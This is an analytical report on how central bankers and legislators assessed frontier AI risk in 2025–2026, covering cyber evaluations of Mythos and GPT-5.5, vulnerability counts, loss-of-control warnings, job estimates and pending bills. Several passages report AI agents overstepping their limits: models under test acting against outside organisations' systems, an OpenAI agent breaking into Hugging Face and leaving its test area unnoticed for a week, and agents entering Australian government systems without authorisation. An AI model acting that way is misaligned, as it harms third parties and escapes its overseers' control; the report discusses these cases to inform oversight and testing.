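Much of the officials' evidence about what AI can do comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which uses two kinds of test. One is a short puzzle in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The other is a "cyber range", a simulated company network where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish.

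The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a 32-step cyber range that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

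The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos did better, finishing the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even a low rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

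That calculation shows why the test conditions matter. The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. At a real bank, the first failed attempt might alert the security team and cause the other four to fail. The institute had also given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say for sure how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

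The institute also measures how fast models are improving, using the length of task they can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The newest figures are rough because only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time, so they can't show how much further its abilities go.

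Some of these limits make the models look weaker than they are. The institute capped the computing power for each short task to compare models over time, and it expected better results without the cap. It is therefore hard to say whether the tests overstate or understate the danger to a real bank. The tests are good evidence that the models improved quickly, and the testers do not sell the models.

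### How many of the 23,019 vulnerabilities were real?

The most striking number in the official documents comes from Anthropic, which said that Mythos had flagged 23,019 "candidate" vulnerabilities in open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse) by 22 May 2026. The Bank's report stated the figure as fact, but Bailey was slightly more careful, writing in a footnote to his letter that Anthropic "claimed to have identified" the candidates.

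Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that the model produces, before anyone has checked it. The table shows what had happened to these candidates by late May, using figures from Anthropic, the Bank and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 |
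| Candidates that Mythos rated high or critical in severity | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked candidates that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked candidates that really were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Findings reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 |

About 91% of the checked candidates were real, which is impressive, but the rate may not apply to the rest because the reviewers had concentrated on the ones Mythos rated most serious. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports 1,726 confirmed findings of every kind, or 7.5% of the 23,019 candidates. Nearly all the others were unchecked, so they could still be real.

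VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, looked at Anthropic's public ledger in September. It counted 202 fixed findings across 113 projects, and more findings that were duplicates or had been withdrawn. On that basis it questioned Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of checked findings were real. It also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

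Part of the disagreement is about which findings count as real. Anthropic counts a finding once an outside security firm confirms it, even if the software's maintainers later decide it isn't worth fixing. Anthropic also calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

There may be so few patches because many of the findings are unimportant, in which case the headline figure exaggerates the danger. Or the maintainers, many of them volunteers, may be unable to keep up. VulnCheck had reported in June that open-source developers and companies' security teams were overwhelmed with vulnerability reports. If that is the main reason, the small number of patches supports Bailey's concern about how fast people could check and repair what AI finds.

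Other companies' figures are easier to trust because they count completed repairs. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, usually discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities in an update. In May it disclosed 26 and said AI had found most of the underlying problems. The company sells protection against cyberattacks, but it had little to gain from inventing flaws in its own products.

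### Did officials rely on a company's word?

Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits when governments believe those models are uniquely powerful. It also chose which discoveries to publish and when. If officials had been wrong to repeat its April warning, banks would have spent a lot of money in response to a product announcement.

The best reply is that the British government had run its own tests, with broadly similar results. The tests also showed that the advance was not confined to Anthropic. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Bailey relied on this in July when he told Hillier that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind.

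The institute also has some evidence from outside simulations. Its staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real problems (AI Security Institute). This is better evidence about defence than attack, because the staff had permission to search and no reason to hide.

The reply is convincing for the claim that frontier models are much better at cyber tasks, but not for the 23,019, which the institute did not check. The institute also did not test whether an attack could spread through the financial system, so that part of the case still depends on officials' own reasoning about suppliers and confidence. Independent testers usually need a company's cooperation to examine a model before its release, which makes them less independent than a regulator with a legal right of access would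 be.

The objection was therefore strongest in April, when most officials outside Britain and the United States had little evidence except Anthropic's announcement. By July there were test results for two companies' models and a visible surge in patches.

### Attacks so far

Real attacks support the claim less than the tests do. In July, Bailey cited no AI-enabled attacks on financial firms and wrote that frontier models seemed so far to have been used mainly to find and fix flaws. At the end of August, The Record reported that Microsoft and others were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

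There have been some AI-enabled attacks, though. In November 2025, before Mythos, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and had breached a small number of the 30. Anthropic did not name the victims, so it isn't publicly known whether any bank was breached. A year later, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google reported that criminals were using increasingly sophisticated AI techniques to plan and carry out attacks.

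None of these cases comes close to the simultaneous disruption that Bailey described. That is somewhat reassuring after a year in which AI improved so quickly, but less so because outsiders cannot reliably tell when an attacker has used AI, and banks do not always disclose attacks they have stopped.

### Which of Bailey's limits still hold?

Bailey gave several reasons why the danger was not yet as great as the test results might suggest, but warned that they might not last. By December, some had weakened.

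He first noted that success in a simulation does not prove that a model can beat a well-defended target. This still holds, since the ranges in the institute's July results also had no active defenders. But simulations are no longer the only evidence. The Record reported that models carried out unauthorised activities against outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute. OpenAI called one incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, a "warning shot", according to Infosecurity Magazine. These incidents show that models can affect real systems without permission, but not that a model could get through a large bank's defences unnoticed.

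Bailey also thought the models struggled to work reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding conditions. The Bank's report based this on a May study by METR, an independent research organisation. METR concluded that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly set themselves up to run without permission, but not robustly. The study did not test cyberattacks, so it is indirect evidence, and the models it describes are now more than six months old.

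Cost is the weakest of the limits. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either of two pre-Mythos Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. The cheapest model made the least progress. A real campaign would need many attempts, but a criminal gang could easily afford hundreds at these prices. The most capable models cost more, so price may still deter some attackers from using them.

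Access is still partly restricted. In October, security professionals had to qualify to use Anthropic's most capable cyber models. But by May, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 more widely, with safeguards that Bailey described as not universally reliable. Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle to restricting access, because their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor who uses them. The institute found in July that the best of them were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Their safeguards barely hindered the tests.

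Those open-weight models matched closed models from before Mythos, and the institute cautioned that later open-weight models might not repeat the jump Mythos had made. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity ("Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber"). By that estimate, they had reached the level of closed models from March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos. If the estimate is right, attackers can probably already download a model close to the best cyber models on sale that spring, though perhaps not yet one equal to Mythos.

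## What do financial authorities say about human control of AI and about jobs?

Most official warnings about AI in 2026 concerned things a central bank would normally watch, such as attacks on payment systems and falling share prices. That autumn, a few of the most senior financial officials also began to ask whether people could keep control of AI, though legislators worried about superintelligence went much further. Officials had been commenting on jobs for longer. It is less obvious why a central bank should warn about either subject.

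### Bailey on models that improve themselves

On 30 September 2026, Andrew Bailey published an essay on the Bank of England's website about who governs frontier AI. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quoted much of it. Bailey wrote that the most advanced models were improving themselves through "recursive learning". He said this resembled "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself" unless people could intervene effectively. The danger he described was loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

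AI companies already use their models to write software, run experiments and grade the answers of newer models during training, and engineers check the results. If models take over more of the checking, the engineers will understand less about why the next model behaves as it does, and a fault that one model cannot detect in its own work may pass to its successor. This could go wrong without any model resisting its developers, because they could have full power to stop a model and still not know when to use it.

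Bailey's wording overstates how complete the loop is, because people still decide what to train and release. His main claim was also conditional, since it was about what "a sufficiently powerful system" might do. The METR study that the Bank cited in July gave only mixed evidence that AI companies' agents could escape control.

Ingham linked the essay to a growing number of incidents of AI companies' agents behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI, for example, had recently admitted that its agents accessed some Australian government systems without authorisation. Such cases show agents exceeding their permissions, which is worrying, but they don't show a model governing its own development. Bailey wrote to the Daily Mail about AI and cyberattacks in July, but he did not mention the incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems.

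### Testing first

Dina reported that Bailey's answer was "unequivocally yes" on whether society should keep the ability to intervene, and to set and revise the limits on AI systems. He proposed starting with rigorous testing of models before and after deployment, to make sure that "intervention is both possible and effective". Regulation was "not, in my view, the right place to start", he said, though regulators could later turn the test results into standards for the financial system.

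In a test of this kind, testers might give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway through, and check whether it does. They could repeat the test when stopping means failing the task, or when the agent has handed part of the work to other agents that never received the order. Testing after deployment matters because customers connect models to tools and data that the developer never tried them with. A model that stops reliably in a laboratory might be harder to stop once it controls a company's payments.

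Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, used the more dramatic name "kill switch" for the proposal. A kill switch shuts a system down, whereas the passages that Ingham and Dina quoted are about intervention more generally, which could also mean changing a model or limiting what it may do. Bailey raised the subject again in a speech in Zurich on 9 November, saying that testing might show a need for more ways for people to intervene, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A switch could be one of them, but he did not assume that it was the right one.

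Two weeks before the essay, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline quotes the objection that American systems would overtake Britain anyway. A British switch could do little about a model running in a data centre in Virginia, and no switch can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Sarah Breeden's circuit breaker for trading, by contrast, would only need to stop orders in a market.

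The case for starting with tests is that nobody yet knows which rules would work, and a law written too early might require a useless safeguard. Countries may also find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on who may sell it. At the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok in October, Bailey said he was more optimistic than he had been a month earlier that countries would align their testing standards, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026).

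But a test doesn't by itself give anyone the power to act on a bad result. If a model ignored an order to stop, the Bank could tell the firms it supervises not to use the model, but it could not prevent the developer from selling it to everyone else. The people most likely to misuse it are probably outside the banks. In Zurich, Bailey also asked for better reporting, monitoring and investigation of AI incidents. That would help outsiders learn about failures, but it doesn't settle who could order a company to withdraw a model.

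### What the committee said on the same day

The essay was Bailey's own. The Financial Policy Committee also published the record of its September meeting on 30 September, and its conclusions focused more on finance. The committee said that "the likelihood that interconnected vulnerabilities in the financial system crystallise has risen", meaning that several weaknesses were now more likely to cause trouble together. Its reasons included AI and renewed conflict in the Middle East.

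This statement described how risks could combine. For instance, an AI-enabled attack that stopped payments would do more damage if hedge funds were already selling shares to repay their lenders. The committee's argument doesn't depend on any model improving itself or escaping control, so a reader could accept all of it and still think Bailey's essay was too speculative.

### Georgieva's race and Holthausen's warning about speed

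Kristalina Georgieva spoke about control in Bangkok on 16 October, on a panel with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. She compared AI to Formula One cars racing with no barriers to protect the audience. "We are racing, and the question is how do we put barriers?" she said, as quoted in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026). She told the industry that it might give humanity "the biggest gift", but that the gift might not be worth having if the car ran people over.

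The comparison suggests that AI companies can keep racing as long as somebody limits the damage, because a barrier protects spectators without slowing the cars. Clark replied that it was more like Formula One at night, "without maybe brakes in the cars". His version is closer to loss of control, because drivers without brakes can't stop even if they all want to. According to Kurtenbach, Anthropic had proposed a month earlier that leading AI companies find a coordinated way to pause development, warning that people might otherwise lose control.

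Georgieva also said that without safeguards "the risks may exceed the opportunities", and that she was not sure society had the ethical foundation it needed. She gave no estimate of either, so this is better read as an argument for safeguards than as an IMF finding. She also had a purely economic concern, that AI could damage the world economy if big productivity gains arrived later than people hoped.

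The head of the IMF considered industry self-regulation appropriate because governments were poorly placed to oversee such a fast-changing technology, though she wanted companies to engage with society and the countries with the largest AI industries to be involved. Clark, an Anthropic executive, wanted firmer rules. He said the company regularly tested its systems and published details, but he did not believe this should be completely voluntary, and he said yes when asked if he favoured regulation by the countries that produce AI. Rules can benefit a large company that already does the tests, but Clark's position at least weakens the idea that the whole industry would resist them.

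Erin Browne, an undersecretary at the US Treasury, said in Bangkok that the IMF was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to positive shocks, including AI. The US government now preferred to call AI "super intelligence" and wanted other IMF member countries to adopt the term in a joint statement. Lars Klingbeil, Germany's finance minister, said he would "continue to call it artificial intelligence."

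Browne had a reasonable point about balance. An institution that looks for threats will tend to find them, and slower growth also hurts people. But a possible gain does not offset a possible disaster the way profits offset losses, because a bank that expects to do well from AI still needs to survive any attack that comes in the meantime.

By late November, officials at the European Central Bank were also worried about speed. Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reported Cornelia Holthausen's warning that rapid advances in technology posed several risks to financial stability. Her concern is easier to connect to a central bank's job than Georgieva's remark about race cars. Supervisors take months to inspect banks and years to write rules, so a fast-changing technology can be in use across the financial system before they have examined it.

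### What the IMF's job figures measure

The IMF's best-known estimates of AI's effect on work come from *Gen-AI*, a staff paper that Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues published in January 2024. They estimated that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide. The share was about 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. The 60% is the share of jobs affected, not a forecast of job losses.

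The economists first used an index that scores each occupation by how much the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median, and used labour surveys to find out how many people worked in such occupations. They then used a second index to estimate whether AI was more likely to help those workers or replace them, based partly on how serious a mistake would be. Judges and telemarketers are both highly exposed, but judges seem much less likely to be replaced because few societies would let software send people to prison without human supervision.

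In advanced economies, 27% of workers were in exposed jobs where AI would probably help them, and 33% were in exposed jobs where it might reduce the need for them. The second number is more relevant to unemployment, but neither is a forecast, because the estimates have no dates and do not count new jobs that AI might create. Because the cut-off is the median, about half of all occupations would count as highly exposed however capable AI was. The paper also predates the AI agents that now carry out long tasks, so the economists' judgements about which jobs are safe may be out of date.

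Officials' statements have sometimes been less careful than the paper. In May 2024 Georgieva said AI was hitting the labour market "like a tsunami", and Reuters reported that she expected the effects within two years, a timeframe that is not in the paper.

The second index also connects jobs with human control. A rule that a person must approve every rejected loan application keeps someone in charge of the decision and employed to make it. If governments and companies stopped insisting on human judgement, some jobs in the 27% group would become more like those in the 33% group.

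Other officials have mostly avoided numbers. Bailey told the BBC in December 2025 that AI would probably displace workers, as the Industrial Revolution did, without causing mass unemployment over time. In a May 2026 speech, Bailey (2026) called AI the likely next "general-purpose technology", one that can change most industries. He thought its benefits might take time and its effects on jobs were uncertain, so he considered investment in skills essential.

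The Federal Reserve has the most direct legal reason to discuss AI's effect on jobs, because Congress gave it the goal of maximum employment. In September 2025 Jerome Powell, then its chair, said AI was probably having some effect on the hiring of young graduates but was not the main reason hiring was weak. He admitted that this was partly a guess.

### When lost jobs become a financial problem

A family that loses its main income suffers even if no bank is affected. Job losses become a matter of financial stability only if they affect lenders, spending or public finances on a large scale.

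A hypothetical bank has 50,000 mortgages of £200,000 each, or £10bn in total. If AI puts 1,000 borrowers out of work, they all default, and the bank recovers 80% of what they owe by selling their homes, it loses £40m. That is 0.4% of its mortgages, which a healthy bank can absorb, though 1,000 families have lost their homes. If 5,000 borrowers default and falling house prices reduce the recovery to 60%, the bank loses £400m, ten times as much from five times as many defaults. Other banks selling homes in the same towns would also recover less.

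AI may also threaten different borrowers from earlier automation, which often replaced factory workers. The IMF economists found that better-educated workers were more exposed to AI, although they were also more likely to benefit from it. These workers tend to have larger mortgages and pay more tax. Lenders usually treat a steady professional salary as a sign that a loan is safe, so if AI made many such salaries less secure at once, banks could find they had underestimated the same risk.

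Tax revenue could fall even if companies become more profitable. Suppose a British firm spends £200,000 on AI and saves £1m in wages, raising its profit by £800,000. If the government used to collect 35% of those wages in income tax and national insurance, it loses £350,000. It gets back £200,000 from 25% corporation tax on the extra profit. The government therefore has £150,000 less, and may also be paying benefits to the former staff. It would recover some of this if the staff found new jobs, or if customers spent what they saved from lower prices.

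The effect on demand is just as uncertain. Shareholders who receive the extra profit will probably spend less of it than the workers would have. A central bank can respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. This works well when a firm has laid off workers because it lacks customers, but less well when it has plenty of customers and no longer needs the workers.

The economist Dani Rodrik told Reuters that many people could lose their jobs if AI delivers large productivity gains, and that the heavy investment in data centres could end in a costly financial correction if it doesn't. He said it was not yet clear which would happen. But job losses and a financial correction could also happen together, if AI replaces many office workers while fierce competition leaves AI companies with little profit. Banks would then face unemployed borrowers and falling share prices at the same time.

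For now, though, job losses are a weaker reason to worry about financial stability than cyberattacks or AI debt. They would probably build up over years, which would give banks time to lend more carefully and governments time to help, whereas an attack on a payment system would leave them only hours to respond. Officials have also mostly discussed jobs as a social and economic question and have said little about the loan losses that would result.

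### Should central bankers talk about this at all?

Elected governments gave central banks independence to carry out particular tasks. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) restates that the Committee's task mainly concerns systemic risk, and its members were not appointed for their knowledge of how to train an AI model. Bailey is also speaking for people who cannot vote him out when he says what "society" should decide about AI.

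Bailey knows that central bank independence is under pressure. At Columbia in April, where he also made his remark about Mythos, he argued in a speech that the concept of independence was incomplete and therefore easier to challenge (Bailey 2026, *Central bank independence*). In September he said that central banks exist to protect stable money and a resilient financial system, and that their authority rests on more than expertise (Bailey 2026, *The institutional form of independent central banks*). He acknowledged critics who think central banks are too close to financial interests and "stand in the way of popular preferences", according to AJ Bell's *Central banks face "serious challenge" from populism*. Central bankers who give opinions about AI, a politically contested technology, could give those critics more to object to.

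Warnings about climate change have already divided central banks. Many argued that it threatened the financial system and joined an international network to study the risk. The Federal Reserve joined too, but left in January 2025, saying the network's work had spread to matters outside the Fed's mandate. Warnings about AI could lead to the same dispute, particularly since the American government already thinks the IMF dwells too much on risk.

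The argument for speaking is that dangers that start outside banks can still damage them. Bailey wrote in his essay that the resilience of banks and payment networks could no longer be considered separately from AI, and that central banks "cannot stand aside". British law largely supports him, since it covers risks to the financial system wherever they come from. If AI agents that nobody could reliably stop were moving deposits or trading bonds, the Bank would have to deal with the consequences, and people would reasonably ask why it had kept quiet.

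In Zurich he added that if the public stopped trusting AI, the value of AI companies could fall until businesses and authorities dealt with the reasons. He argued that "AI will succeed as a tool of humans" and that public confidence depends on people being able to intervene reliably. On this argument, human control falls within the Bank's responsibilities because it affects share prices and AI debt. The link is plausible but rather broad, because almost any scandal at a large company could affect its share price.

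Central bankers' limited expertise in AI matters less than it might seem, as long as they stick to what they can judge. The Bank doesn't need its own theory of self-improving AI to work out what would happen to payments if a widely used model had to be switched off, and it can rely on the AI Security Institute for technical questions. Its statements about how close models are to governing themselves are less well founded, because its officials are repeating other people's views with the authority of a central bank.

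Bailey's proposal for testing seems well within his role, because the results would help supervisors decide what banks may safely use, and he left any wider regulation for later. His view that society should keep the power to intervene is political, but few people would disagree with it in principle. It would be harder to agree on how much to give up to keep that power, for example whether to delay a model that could speed up medical research because testers were unsure they could stop it. A central bank can estimate how such a delay would affect growth and financial risk, but Parliament would have to decide whether the delay was justified.

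## Which AI risks do legislators emphasise?

Legislators have no financial mandate, and most of what they say about AI has little to do with banks. In 2025 and 2026 they mainly described advanced AI as a contest with China, a technology people might lose control of, a danger to children and consumers, a threat to jobs, a source of power for a few companies, or an opportunity that could be lost through regulation. Some used several of these descriptions at once.

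### The Senate vote on state laws

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill clause that would have withheld some federal broadband money from states that enforced their own AI laws. The House had approved a ten-year ban on such laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had argued that differing state rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed removing the clause because she wanted states to be able to protect children, and musicians whose voices AI can imitate, until Congress passed its own rules.

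The count exaggerates how much senators agreed, because even Cruz voted to remove the clause once it was certain to fail. But the clause failed because Blackburn and a few other Republicans would not accept it, although much of the technology industry wanted it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revived the idea in June 2026 when they published a draft of a wider AI law that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

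### Rivalry with China and the cost of rules

Cruz argued for light regulation at a hearing on "winning the AI race" on 8 May 2025. He credited America's lead in internet companies to the light rules of the 1990s and blamed heavier regulation for Europe's weaker technology industry. The comparison is weak evidence because Europe also had less venture capital and many separate national markets.

House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument on 13 September 2026, after a summer of AI security incidents. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Johnson had also signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the midterm elections.

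British ministers have talked more about productivity. On 20 May 2026 an MP asked in the Commons where the government's AI bill was. A minister replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI action plan and that IT and AI had "driven productivity revivals", according to *Artificial Intelligence* in Hansard, Parliament's official record. Productivity gains from AI wouldn't show that a safety law would have prevented them. The MP also wanted growth, but thought Britain could lead in AI services by concentrating on "trust and standards". In July another minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

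John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wanted America to race China and also to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). He said AI might not need "unlimited" self-improvement. The airplane comparison supports combining competition with regulation, because America led the world in building airliners while a federal agency decided which ones could fly. But a new airliner takes years to design, and regulators would have much less time to examine each new AI model.

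### Losing control of AI

In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. A year later they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. In the letter, which Solender obtained, they cited recent break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The week before, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that they feared their companies' products threatened human existence.

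The break-ins are good evidence that outside testing is needed, because the companies had failed to stop their own agents from entering other people's systems. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction, but the letter's argument does not depend on that risk.

Obernolte and Trahan put loss of control into a more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they and four colleagues from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026 (Representative Jay Obernolte's office (2026), *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Reportable incidents would include loss of control and a model "deceiving its developer to subvert controls", if it happened outside a planned test and materially increased the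 risk of catastrophe (Representative Trahan's office (2026), *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*). In an August statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan said Congress was "in a race against the clock" and had to act before the next major incident.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, announcing a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders asked whether people wanted an intelligence that "could act independently of human control".

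The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Models already outperform people at many intellectual tasks, so regulators would need a more exact test for the first criterion. The second criterion is closer to what Sanders fears but harder to test safely.

### Children, jobs and corporate power

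Hawley has also campaigned on children's safety. On 16 September 2025 he chaired a Senate hearing where parents described how their teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Such cases can show that a product is dangerous to some users, but not how often it causes harm.

Congress has found it easier to legislate on harms like these. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. In January 2026 the Senate passed a second bill, which would let victims of sexual fakes sue those responsible, but it had not become law by June, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

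The same two senators then tried to agree a bill on the safety of advanced AI, but by 29 September 2026 their talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Agreement was easier on fake sexual images, which have identifiable victims and few defenders, than on catastrophic risk, where a law would impose costs on some of America's most valuable companies to prevent something that has not happened yet.

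Senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). In October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

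In October 2025 Sanders released a report by Senate committee staff warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. The staff used ChatGPT to judge how far each occupation could be automated. This method is much weaker than the IMF economists' and produced a much bolder claim. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres.

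Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, put more emphasis on who makes decisions about AI. He wrote on 23 November 2026 that the American people, "not a small handful of tech leaders", should decide how companies develop it (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He wanted independent testing, legal liability for developers and a vote on an existing competition bill. He cited recent cyber disruption as evidence, which supports testing more than competition law. He also asked for more oversight of how the AI industry finances itself, one of the few points where a senator's proposals overlapped with the central banks' warnings about AI debt.

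### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main danger | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Loss of control, cyberattacks | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Catastrophic incidents | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Loss of control | Introduced July 2026 |
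| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Superintelligence | Announced 23 September 2026 |
| Advanced AI safety bill | Cruz, Klobuchar | Not settled | No agreement by 29 September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Alex Sobel | Superintelligence | Introduced 8 September 2026, without government support |

American bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced if they have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and their leaders now say that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hickenlooper expected his party to hold at most 56 seats, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump, who in September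 called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, could still veto any bill that passed.

### Superintelligence at Westminster

Peers have discussed human extinction more openly than most MPs. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction". He feared that there might be only about five years to do so, though he offered that figure as a guess (Hansard (2026)).

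In another debate three weeks later, a peer compared a possible agreement on superintelligence with weapons treaties that over 98% of countries had ratified. The peer also repeated a point by Baroness Harding about the Warnock committee, which proposed in the 1980s that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days (Hansard (2026)). Nobody could keep embryos alive for that long at the time, so the comparison supports the case for legislating early. However, 14 days is easy to count, and nobody has an equally clear measure of when a model becomes superintelligent.

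Not everyone at Westminster focuses on superintelligence. In the Lords debate on 4 June about his proposals for AI regulation, Lord Holmes asked for a law covering all industries, to protect "citizens, creatives, consumers, innovators and investors" (Hansard (2026)). Demands for binding rules also predate the present campaign. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that in 2023 the Conservative MP Damian Collins argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe.

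The non-profit ControlAI, which began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, has prompted much of the talk of superintelligence. It briefs parliamentarians one at a time and asks them to sign a statement, which mainly says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems (ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside evaluation, reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, a number it took from ControlAI. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the figure at "more than 125" in late July.

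According to ControlAI (2026), the group had briefed over 200 parliamentarians by January 2026 and signed up more than 110. That is a large number for a new campaign on an unfamiliar subject, and the signatories include a former AI minister and a former defence secretary. But it is fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses, even if every signatory sits at Westminster, and The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* says ControlAI includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The success rate was roughly half, but politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation. Some may also have signed mainly because they wanted binding regulation.

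Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, cited in July the OpenAI agent that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice that the agent had left its test area. Berger could not believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find the story. She said companies were racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it might be an existential threat.

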